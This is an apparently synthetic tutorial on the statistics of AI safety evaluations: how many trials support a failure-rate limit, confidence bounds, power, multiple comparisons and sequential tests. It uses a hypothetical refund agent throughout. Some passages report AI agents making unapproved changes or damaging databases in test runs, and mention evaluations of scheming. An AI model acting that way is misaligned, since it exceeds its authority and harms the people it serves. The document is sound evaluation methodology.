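# How many evaluation trials a safety claim about an AI system requires

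## What a safety claim says and what a trial can show

In a safety evaluation, testers run an AI system a limited number of times, count the runs that end in a specified failure, and draw a conclusion about how the system will behave in use. Suppose a company has built an AI agent that handles refund requests and can pay out money. The company worries that the agent will make a payment above its limit without a human's approval. Testers run 500 sessions and see no such payment. The company now expects a million sessions with real customers and wants to know what it can claim about them.

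Five hundred test sessions without an unauthorised payment do not show that the agent will never make one. If the test sessions resemble the real ones, they support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than about 0.6% of sessions, or 1 in 167, by a formula that the next section derives. Over a million sessions, 0.6% comes to about 6,000 unauthorised payments. The true number could be zero, but 500 clean sessions are too few to rule out several thousand. It also matters whether the test sessions resemble the real ones. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares evaluations to driving exams, which some bad drivers pass.

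A gap of this size between test and use is normal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

### The basic terms

A *trial* is one run of the system that a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores as failure or no failure. For the refund agent, a trial is a session. In other tests it is a single prompt, or a whole campaign by a red team (people who attack a system to find its faults). A count of trials means little unless the evaluator says what counts as one trial. In an example from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an expert sends a hundred probes that together make up one trial, because the expert bases each probe on the reply to the last.

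Kaur also points to the model card for Claude 2, the document describing the model, in which Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one trial from a stated population of situations ends in the specified failure. It is a probability because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 office-software tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and checked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. No model damaged the database on every run of any task. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in only one task, where it made a change without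 the required board approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run of the task would miss the fault 84% of the time.

The same result shows why the population matters. If real sessions drew on Khurdi's 20 tasks in equal shares, and the other 19 caused no failures, this model would fail in about 0.8% of sessions. If every session were the approval task, the same model would fail in about 16%. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are standard question sets. According to ExecutiveGov, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. Claims about future use nearly always concern the broader population.

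The simplest model of a test treats the trials as independent, with one constant failure rate p, like tosses of a weighted coin. Independence means that the outcome of one session does not change the chances in another. Khurdi ensured this by giving every run a freshly loaded database. The failure rate can be constant even if some tasks are more dangerous than others, as long as the tester picks each session's task at random from the population. Every session then has the same chance of failure before its task is picked. The model breaks down when testers repeat a few tasks many times, or when someone updates the agent halfway through the test. Later sections relax these assumptions, but the model is the right place to start because it makes the chance that n sessions all pass easy to calculate, as (1 − p)ⁿ.

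The *tolerable rate*, p0, is the highest failure rate at which the safety claim counts as true. A *clean run* is a set of trials with no observed failure, and *false certification* means passing a system whose failure rate is above the tolerable rate. Suppose the company sets the tolerable rate at 1 in 1,000 sessions and releases the agent after a clean run of 500. An agent that fails in 1 of every 500 sessions on average, twice the tolerable rate, would pass 37% of the time.

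*Power* is the probability that a test accepts a claim that is true by a stated margin. An agent that fails once in 5,000 sessions has one-fifth of the failure rate the company allows, and the 500-session rule passes it about 90% of the time. The rule therefore has good power at that margin, but it also too often certifies agents that don't meet the company's requirement.

Which of these numbers protects the public depends on what the test is designed to prove. When a test is designed to prove safety, low power hurts the developer, because a safe system may fail to pass. Low power puts the public at risk when the test is designed to prove danger, because a dangerous system may go undetected. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses *power* in this second sense, for studies of how much an AI model helps people do harm. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety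 concern, on the ground that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

The *confidence level* describes how a method performs over many uses. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains that if people sampled the same population many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A safety claim usually needs only a one-sided interval, with an upper limit and no lower one. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent is safe, which also depends on what the company knew before the test.

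### From exposure to a tolerable rate

At a million sessions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a thousand failures a day. The number of incidents depends on the amount of use, or exposure, as well as the failure rate, so a company should set its tolerable failure rate by dividing the number of incidents it could accept by the exposure. If it could accept ten unauthorised payments a day across those million sessions, the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000.

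| Failure rate per session | Expected failures a day at a million sessions | Chance that 500 test sessions are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.95% |

The 500-session test would almost certainly expose an agent that fails once in a hundred sessions. It can barely distinguish the bottom three rows from one another, although the number of customers and payments affected varies by a factor of a hundred across them.

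Because not every failure does harm, a safety claim can allow a higher failure rate. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) expresses the expected loss per use as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm after the safeguards have acted, and the average severity of that harm. If a separate check at the bank stopped nine in ten of the agent's bad payments, the company could accept a failure rate ten times higher for the same number of losses. To support the nine-in-ten figure, it would need to test the check on cases where the agent has already made a bad payment. The formula covers only harm from failures, but an agent can also do harm while working as intended or when someone misuses it.

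Severity matters as much as volume. Aviation has the most developed practice for taking severity into account. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ties the allowable probability of a failure to its effect. For a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, the allowable probability is on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. For a catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft, it is on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less.

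The legal terms behind these figures refer directly to exposure. The US regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a "probable" failure as one expected at least once in the life of each airplane of a type, and an "extremely remote" failure as one that may occur a few times in the combined lives of all airplanes of that type. The FAA does not accept a calculated rate of 1 in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

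### Four claims that need different evidence

People who call a system safe after a test may mean any of four things, and a number of trials that supports one can be far too small to support another.

The simplest safety claim is that a system's failure rate is below a limit, p0. The evaluator sets p0, runs the trials and checks whether the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below p0. Kaur calculated that it takes 299 trials without a failure to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system that fails 1% of the time below 5%, and 2,995 for a system that fails once in 1,000 trials. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials.

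A company may instead claim that its new agent fails less often than the old one. Testing this takes more trials than most people expect, because both failure rates are uncertain and the evaluator has to detect the difference between them. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% risk of reporting an improvement when there is none. The total for both systems is roughly 25 times the number needed to put a 1% limit on one system's failure rate. Even if the new agent does fail less often, its failure rate may still be unacceptable.

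Failing to find a difference between two systems does not show that they are equally safe, because a small test will usually find none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests for this situation. The evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then has to show that the true difference is smaller than that.

The claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability is a different kind of claim. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an "inability argument", meaning that the system could not carry out a set of tasks even if nobody tried to stop it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the claim into a test of whether the system's success rate at the dangerous task is below a threshold p0, so the mathematics is the same as for any other limit on a rate. They applied the test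 to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that an ability was absent had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

But a system's success rate depends on how people prompt it and what tools they give it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In the original benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More trials under the original procedure would only have measured the 5% more precisely. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on ability at all. The statistical test is still valid if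 its users claim only a limit on the success rate under one procedure, but most people who say that a model "cannot" do something mean more than that.

The most demanding claim is that no failure will occur in a given number of uses. Under the simple model, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An agent that fails once in a million sessions has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million. To have a 95% chance of no failure in those sessions, it would need a failure rate below about 1 in 19 million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take some 58 million test sessions without a failure, more than fifty times the number the claim covers. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the risk from the queries most likely to cause a failure, instead of waiting for failures to appear.

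### Why one failure can settle a claim and a clean run cannot

"The agent cannot pay out above its limit" is a claim about every possible session, so a single payment above the limit refutes it, if the grader scored that session correctly. Further testing of that version of the agent cannot then make the claim true.

A claim about a failure rate allows for some failures, so one failure need not refute it. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 sessions will fail at least once in 500 sessions 39% of the time. Three or more failures would be hard to reconcile with that rate, since they would occur only about 1.4% of the time. A single failure can even count in a system's favour. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% on a test of 520 prompts. The higher rate would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate.

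A clean run cannot prove that failures never happen, because for any number of sessions there is some failure rate above zero that would still make a clean run likely. More sessions lower the upper limit on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives a small example, from a check on how often an evaluation method raises false signals. The check found none in 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9%. The verdict was still "safety confirmed" because the tolerance fixed beforehand was 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would not have been enough to confirm safety.

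The refund company's test has neither supported nor refuted its claim, because its tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000 and 500 clean sessions give an upper limit about six times that rate. Under Srivastava's rules, evaluators must fix the threshold before they test, and nobody may treat a system as safe while the claim is unresolved.

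## How many trials a fixed-size test needs

The refund company can calculate how many clean sessions it needs to support its limit of 1 in 1,000. The calculation is simplest for a fixed-size test, in which the testers choose the number of trials and the pass mark before they start and judge the result only at the end.

### The clean-run formula

The company wants a rule that rarely passes an agent whose failure rate is above the limit, p0. The chance of a clean run, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls as p rises, so the unacceptable agent most likely to slip through is one whose rate is only just above p0. If that agent passes no more than 5% of the time, every worse agent passes less often still. The company therefore needs

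(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln 0.05. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − p0) reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0).

For a limit of 1 in 100, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Engineers who test batches of parts use the same formula. According to the documentation of reliability, a Python package, showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence requires testing 2,995 items, and any failure during the test means missing that target.

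The refund company can count its first 500 sessions towards the 2,995 if it has not changed the agent since and if a failure anywhere in the 2,995 counts against it.

Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than setting a stricter limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of trials from 2,995 to 4,603, an increase of about 50%.

Solving the same equation for the rate gives the 95% upper limit after n clean trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 500 trials it is 0.597%, the "1 in 167" of the previous section. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives an approximation that people can work out in their heads, the *rule of three*. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996, and the rule works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.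 For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons. They noted that even with 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare an operation the "method of choice" based on one such series.

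### An exact bound, and why the usual one fails near zero

The rule of three applies only to clean runs. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave a bound for any number of failures, with charts for planning sample size. If a test produces k failures in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a system would have exactly a 5% chance of producing k or fewer failures in n trials. When k = 0, this is the clean-run bound. For 500 sessions, the limit is 0.60% after no failures, 0.95% after one, 1.25% after two and 1.54% after three.

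Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends and so raises the upper limit. Srivastava gives a two-sided upper limit of 6.0% for 60 agent runs without a violation, while the one-sided limit for the same runs is 4.9%. A company that planned its test around the two-sided limit would need 368 clean trials instead of 299 to get the upper limit below 1%.

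Many evaluation reports use neither version. They use a normal approximation based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the approximate 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

After a run with no failures, p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the testers had proved that failures never happen. According to statistics lecture notes from MIT, the interval's chance of containing the true rate falls to zero as the true rate does. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions, 61% of 500-session tests have no failures. The interval excludes the true rate in all of those tests, so the supposed 95% interval contains it at most 39% of the time.

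The approximation is also badly wrong after one failure. A one-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.53% for one failure in 500 sessions, which is lower than the exact limit for no failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, generated test results from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the approximate 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is small, but most of the simulated rates were far from zero, where the approximation works best, while safety claims usually concern rates close to zero. Medical researchers had the same difficulty decades ago. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximations do not work when a study finds no adverse events, and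 that such studies often report no interval.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what to use instead. Bowyer and his co-authors prefer the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper and Pearson's exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that some regulators require exact intervals despite the extra width, because their coverage never falls below the stated confidence level.

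For a claim that a failure rate is below a limit, the exact method's guarantee seems worth the extra trials. The one-sided Wilson limit drops below 1% after 268 trials without a failure, 31 fewer than the exact method needs. But an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 trials without failing, which is more than the 5% risk the company had agreed to. A Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand needs 298 trials, one fewer than the exact method.

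### Giving a safe system a fair chance to pass

The calculation so far limits the chance that a bad agent passes, but it does little to keep a good agent from failing. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100 sessions and the agent fails once in 200, half the rate allowed. It will still fail the 299-trial test about 78% of the time. An agent with a tenth of the allowed failure rate will fail the test about 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing a clean-run test, an agent needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit, whatever the limit is.

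A company can improve these odds by allowing some failures and running more trials. It picks the number of failures it will accept, then finds the smallest test in which an agent exactly at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of staying within that number. JMP's *Statistical Details for the Reliability Demonstration Calculator*, the documentation for a statistics program, sets out the same rule for testing equipment. For a limit of 1 in 100, the plans look like this:

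| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at half the limit (1 in 200) | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99.9% |

All four plans protect the public equally, because each passes an agent at the limit at most 5% of the time. The extra trials increase the test's power, which is the chance that it passes an agent safer than the limit. How many trials the company should run depends on how safe it believes its agent is. If pilot runs suggest a failure rate around 1 in 1,000, then 473 trials with one failure allowed is a sensible plan. If the rate is probably nearer 1 in 200, the company needs about 1,941 trials for a good chance of passing, six and a half times as many as the clean-run test. It might do better to spend the money on improving the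 agent.

For larger tests there is a formula that approximates the number. If p1 is the failure rate the company believes its agent has,

n = [z₁√(p0(1 − p0)) + z₂√(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of false certification, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. With p0 at 1% and p1 at 0.5%, the formula gives 1,990 trials, close to the exact 1,941. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute, gives this formula with the warning that n × p0 should be above about 5. In a clean-run plan, n × p0 is always about 3, so planners should use the exact method there.

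The testers must choose their plan before they see any results. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473 trials with one failure allowed. Each plan alone has a false-certification risk of 5%. But the extension gives an agent at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises the risk to 7.6%. A test can allow extensions and early stops without losing its guarantee, but only if the testers build them into the plan, as a later section explains.

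### Comparing two systems

To plan a test of whether a new agent fails less often than the old one, with equal numbers of trials on each, the company can use the formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator:

n per system = [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] × [(z₁ + z₂)/(pA − pB)]².

The first bracket is the random variation from the two systems, and the second is the required certainty divided by the gap between their failure rates. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the first bracket is 0.014875 and the second, squared, is about 247,300. Their product is about 3,679 prompts per system, the figure from Kaur in the previous section.

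With 3,679 prompts each, the old system should fail about 37 times and the new one about 18. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates, the typical size of its random error, is 0.20 percentage points. The testers can report an improvement if the measured drop is at least 1.645 standard errors, or 0.33 points. The true drop is 0.5 points, so the measured drop will exceed 0.33 points in about 80% of such tests. If the testers also want to detect a change for the worse, they need a two-sided test and, by Kaur's figures, 4,670 prompts per system.

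Kaur found that the chance of detecting the same improvement drops to about 23% with only 520 prompts per system, the size of a widely used public benchmark.

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as failures become rarer and shrinks quickly as the improvement gets larger. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 37,000 prompts per system, while detecting a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 830. The formula is only rough in the second case, because the better system is expected to fail less than once in the whole test.

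A company may only want to show that an update did not make its agent much worse. Suppose both versions have a true failure rate of 1% and the company wants to rule out an increase of half a percentage point. The same formula, with the half-point margin in place of the difference, gives about 4,900 prompts per version. Showing that the agent did not get much worse therefore takes no fewer prompts than showing that it improved.

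Testers can sometimes manage with fewer trials by giving both systems the same prompts. McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired results, uses only the prompts on which one system passes and the other fails. Suppose the old system fails on 1% of prompts and the new one fails on exactly half of those and no others. Five prompts on which only the old system fails are then enough for a one-sided 5% test, because if each system were equally likely to be the one that fails, all five differences would favor the new system only 1 time in 32. Running about 1,350 prompts through both systems gives an 80% chance of finding five. If the two systems fail on unrelated prompts, pairing barely reduces the number of trials needed. The reduction therefore depends on how consistently the prompts cause failures, which a company can estimate from a pilot.

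*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared language models with and without an added safety layer, judging whether each response to a conversation containing signs of risk escalated the case properly. The researchers calculated that McNemar's test, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level, needed at least 197 conversations per model. That is far below 3,679 because they were looking for a much bigger effect, 0.20 on a scale called Cohen's h. A rise from 45% to 55% is an effect of about that size, and so is a fall from 1% to zero. A fall from 1% to 0.5% is only about 0.06, and 197 conversations would probably miss it.

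### Making many claims at once

Companies usually test for more than one kind of failure. Suppose the refund company divides the possible harms into 20 categories, sets a limit of 1 in 100 for each, and runs 299 trials per category. If the agent's failure rate in every category is just above the limit, each category has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one category passes by luck is 64%.

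The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the permitted error by the number of claims. For 20 categories, each test is allowed a 0.25% risk of error instead of 5%, and the clean-run formula becomes ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99, which gives 597 clean trials in each category, or 11,940 in all. The correction works even if failures in different categories tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The number of trials needed per category rises slowly as the list grows. With 100 categories, the company would need 757 in each.

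If the company will announce which categories passed, and perhaps release the agent for those uses only, it needs the correction and therefore 597 trials per category. If it will release the agent only when all 20 categories pass, 299 trials per category are enough. Any agent that should not be released has at least one category above its limit, and that category will pass at most 5% of the time.

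Good agents rarely pass under the all-or-nothing rule. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials in every category, a tenth of the allowed rate, would pass all 20 clean-run tests about once in 400 attempts. Allowing up to three failures in 773 trials per category would raise its chance to 85%, for a total of 15,460 trials. Spreading 299 trials across all the categories would not work, because each category would get about 15, and 15 clean trials give an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate.

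Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both the Bonferroni correction and a more lenient one named after Simes, which ranks the results from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With 20 claims, the standard is 0.25% for the strongest result, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third, and so on, and it is enough for any one result to meet its own standard. In its basic form, however, the Simes method shows only that at least one of the abilities is below its threshold, which is much less than most safety claims need.

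*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation (2026)* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages. The English result alone supports an upper limit of only 3.9% on the rate of unsafe responses. Tagalog had five unsafe responses, and a gap that large from English has a 2.9% probability of arising by chance on a one-sided Fisher exact test, a method for comparing small counts. That would meet a 5% standard for a single comparison, but with five languages to compare against English, the Bonferroni standard is 1%, which Tagalog misses. Swahili and Bengali, with eight unsafe responses each, meet it. The paper avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons by leading with a single pooled test of English against the rest,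 which gave a probability of 0.13%. The pooled test provides strong evidence that English differs from the others as a group, but it does not establish the gap for each language.

A strict correction for multiple comparisons protects the public only when a test is designed to prove safety, because in a test designed to find harm it makes harm harder to establish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore advises against stringent corrections in studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

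### Certifying a system across many settings

The company may also want to make its claim separately for every country where it operates, and to know whether it could plan the test so that sessions in one country count as evidence about another. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out when that is possible. They considered a tester who wants to estimate a system's average performance in each of m environments, with an error of at most ε in each.

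They proved that for some sets of environments, every method needs a number of trials at least proportional to m/ε². In their proof, each environment consists of a single input that appears in no other environment, so trials on one input give no information about the others. The model fails on each input either slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Telling which takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, and the tester needs that many for each of the m environments. Choosing each trial based on earlier results does not help. Estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment does not help either, because the tester does not know which environment that is.

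Testing each environment separately comes close to this minimum. With a Bonferroni-style correction, the number of trials needed is proportional to m × ln(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the allowed chance of a large error in any environment.

The 1/ε² part comes from the proof's use of failure rates near 50%, where random variation is greatest. Estimating such a rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 trials, whereas 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that a rate is below 1%. Testing for rare failures therefore takes far fewer trials per environment, but if the environments have nothing in common, the company still has to run that many in each one.

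Real environments usually overlap, so one trial can provide evidence about several of them. Wu and his co-authors have the tester draw all trials from one shared pool and, for each environment, give more weight to sessions that are more common there than in the pool. The number of trials then grows with the product of 1 + V and the same logarithm, where V measures how poorly the best possible pool represents the environment it fits worst. V is zero if all the environments are identical and m − 1 if they don't overlap at all.

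Suppose the company operates in 20 countries. In each, 90% of sessions are of kinds that occur everywhere in the same proportions, and 10% are of kinds found only there. The best pool takes about two-thirds of its sessions from the common kinds and splits the rest equally among the 20 countries' local kinds. Then 1 + V is about 1.8, compared with 20 if the countries had nothing in common, so the bound on the number of trials is about 11 times smaller.

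Even when environments overlap, adding more of them can still increase the number of trials needed. Wu and his co-authors also proved that for some sets of environments this number grows with the logarithm of m, even when V is at most 1. Their method assumes that the tester knows how common each kind of session is in every environment. The refund company could estimate this from its records in the countries where it already operates, but in a new market it would have to guess.

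## How fast a test can tell a safe system from an unsafe one

Suppose the refund company wants a test that passes an unsafe agent at most 5% of the time and fails a safe one at most 5% of the time. If an unsafe agent fails in 1% of sessions and a safe one in 0.1%, a fixed-size test needs 628 sessions, with up to two failures allowed. If the safe agent fails in 0.5% of sessions instead, the test needs about 3,140, with up to 22 failures allowed. The second test is five times as long because each session provides much less evidence for distinguishing 1% from 0.5% than for distinguishing 1% from 0.1%. Statisticians can measure the evidence a session provides, and this measure sets a minimum length for any test.

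### Evidence as a running total

An acceptable system fails in a fraction p_s of sessions, and an unacceptable one in a fraction p_u. After each session, the testers can calculate how probable the outcome was under each rate. The *likelihood ratio* here is the probability under p_s divided by the probability under p_u. If p_s is 0.5% and p_u is 1%, a session without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and a session with a failure has a ratio of 0.005/0.01, or one half.

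The likelihood ratios of independent sessions multiply, so their logarithms add, and the log likelihood ratio is a running total of the evidence. Each clean session adds 0.00504 to it and each failure subtracts 0.693, so one failure cancels about 138 clean sessions. After 500 clean sessions the total is 2.52, so the result is about 12 times as probable if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. With one failure among the 500, the total is 1.82 and the likelihood ratio is about 6. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) call this total by an older name, the "weight of evidence", in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*.

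The total is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of one hypothesis.

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average amount that one trial adds to the total when a particular hypothesis is true. If the agent is safe, 99.5% of sessions add 0.00504 and 0.5% subtract 0.693, for an average gain of 0.00155 nats. In general,

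D(p_s, p_u) = p_s × ln(p_s/p_u) + (1 − p_s) × ln((1 − p_s)/(1 − p_u)).

If the agent is unsafe, the total falls by an average of D(p_u, p_s), or 0.00194 nats a session. The two divergences differ because each weights the outcomes by their probabilities under its own hypothesis. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics II* describes the total as a random walk that drifts upward under one hypothesis and downward under the other.

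In the example, the standard deviation of one session's contribution is about 32 times the average gain. The drift grows in proportion to the number of sessions, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the drift equals the noise after about 1,000 sessions. Before that, an unsafe agent with lucky results can easily look like a safe agent with unlucky ones.

The KL divergence also gives a quick estimate of a test's length. Polson and his co-authors show that, when the hypothesis in the numerator is true, the average time for the likelihood ratio to reach b is about ln b divided by the KL divergence. In the example, a safe agent would need about 2,980 sessions on average to reach a ratio of 100.

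### What no test can beat

Three classical results use the KL divergence to set limits on testing. They differ in which error they concern and in whether the testers fix the number of trials beforehand.

*Stein's lemma* is about a fixed-size test in which the testers hold one error steady and make the other as small as they can. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of failing a safe agent. As the number of trials n grows, the lowest achievable chance of passing an unsafe agent shrinks roughly as

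e^(−n × D(p_s, p_u)).

TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* pairs this with an older result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Stein's lemma then gives that test's performance. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, each further tenfold cut in false certification eventually takes about 1,490 more trials. The lemma describes only the long-run rate, so it doesn't give an exact size for a test of a few thousand trials.

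If the safe agent never fails, the formula is exact for any number of trials. D(0, p_u) is then −ln(1 − p_u), and the chance that an unsafe agent passes is (1 − p_u)ⁿ, which is the clean-run formula from the previous section.

*Chernoff information* applies when the testers want both errors to shrink together. It takes its name from the statistician Herman Chernoff, who attached an index of efficiency to tests of this kind in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952). To calculate it, find the rate p* between p_s and p_u that is equally far from both, as the KL divergence measures distance:

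C = D(p*, p_s) = D(p*, p_u).

The weighted average of the two errors then shrinks roughly as e^(−n × C), whatever the weights. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, p* is 0.72% and C is 0.000434 nats, a little over a quarter of the KL divergence. In the long run, cutting both errors tenfold therefore takes about 5,300 more trials, compared with 1,490 for cutting false certification alone.

Chernoff information, C, also gives a bound that holds for any number of trials, n. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* proves that the best test's two error rates never add up to more than e^(−n × C). The bound guarantees that 5,300 trials will bring their sum down to 10% or less, though by exact calculation about 3,140 are enough.

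*Wald's lower bound* covers every test, including those that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It limits the average number of trials. Let α be the chance of failing a safe system and β the chance of passing an unsafe one. When the system is safe,

average number of trials ≥ D(1 − α, β) / D(p_s, p_u).

The bound goes back to *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). *A Lower Bound for the Average Sample Number of a Sequential Test* (Hoeffding, 1953) gives a lower limit for arbitrary tests of this kind. The form above is a special case of a lemma in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014).

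Each trial adds D(p_s, p_u) to the running total on average, so the average final total is D(p_s, p_u) multiplied by the average number of trials, even if the testers decide when to stop by looking at the results. The verdict summarizes those results, so it cannot separate the two hypotheses better than the full record does. With both errors at 5%, a "pass" verdict has a 95% chance under the safe hypothesis and a 5% chance under the unsafe one. The divergence between those two chances is 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19, or 2.65 nats, so the trials must supply at least that much on average.

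Dividing 2.65 by 0.00155 gives a minimum of about 1,700 trials to tell a 1% failure rate from 0.5% when the system is safe. To tell 1% from 0.1%, the divergence is 0.00674 nats and the minimum is about 390. When the system is unsafe, the minimum falls to about 1,360 for the first comparison and 190 for the second, because failures move the total quickly and an unsafe system fails more often.

The bound limits only the average number of trials, so an individual test can end sooner. Stopping early can't shorten testing much for an agent that never fails. Any test that always passes such an agent, and passes an agent that fails 1% of the time with at most 5% probability, needs at least 298 trials on average to pass the agent that never fails, compared with 299 for the ordinary clean-run test.

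Wald and Wolfowitz proved that one test, described in the next section, needs the fewest trials on average under both hypotheses, and it comes close to the bound. But its advantage depends on the true failure rate being one of the two that the testers named. If an agent fails in 0.72% of sessions, the test's running total has no drift in either direction, so the test can take a long time to reach a decision. Hoeffding (1960) derived lower limits on the average number of trials for such in-between rates.

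Kaufmann and her co-authors compare how many observations fixed-size and flexible tests need in the long run when measurements follow a bell curve. When the testers know the two possible averages and only have to decide which system has which, the best fixed-size test needs about four times as many observations as the flexible one. When the averages are unknown, the flexible test loses this advantage. For yes-or-no outcomes from two systems with unknown rates, the fixed-size test can even need fewer observations. A company comparing two agents should therefore not assume that a flexible test will need only a quarter as many observations.

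The bound also applies to decisions about agents already in use. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate how many live episodes an organisation needs before it can approve a change to an agent. If an agent does harm in 16.5% of episodes, showing that it is below a 25% ceiling with error rates of 5% takes at least 126 episodes on average. This number is relatively small because the harm rates are high.

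### Why rarer failures and closer rates cost more

This table applies the same 5% standard to several pairs of rates.

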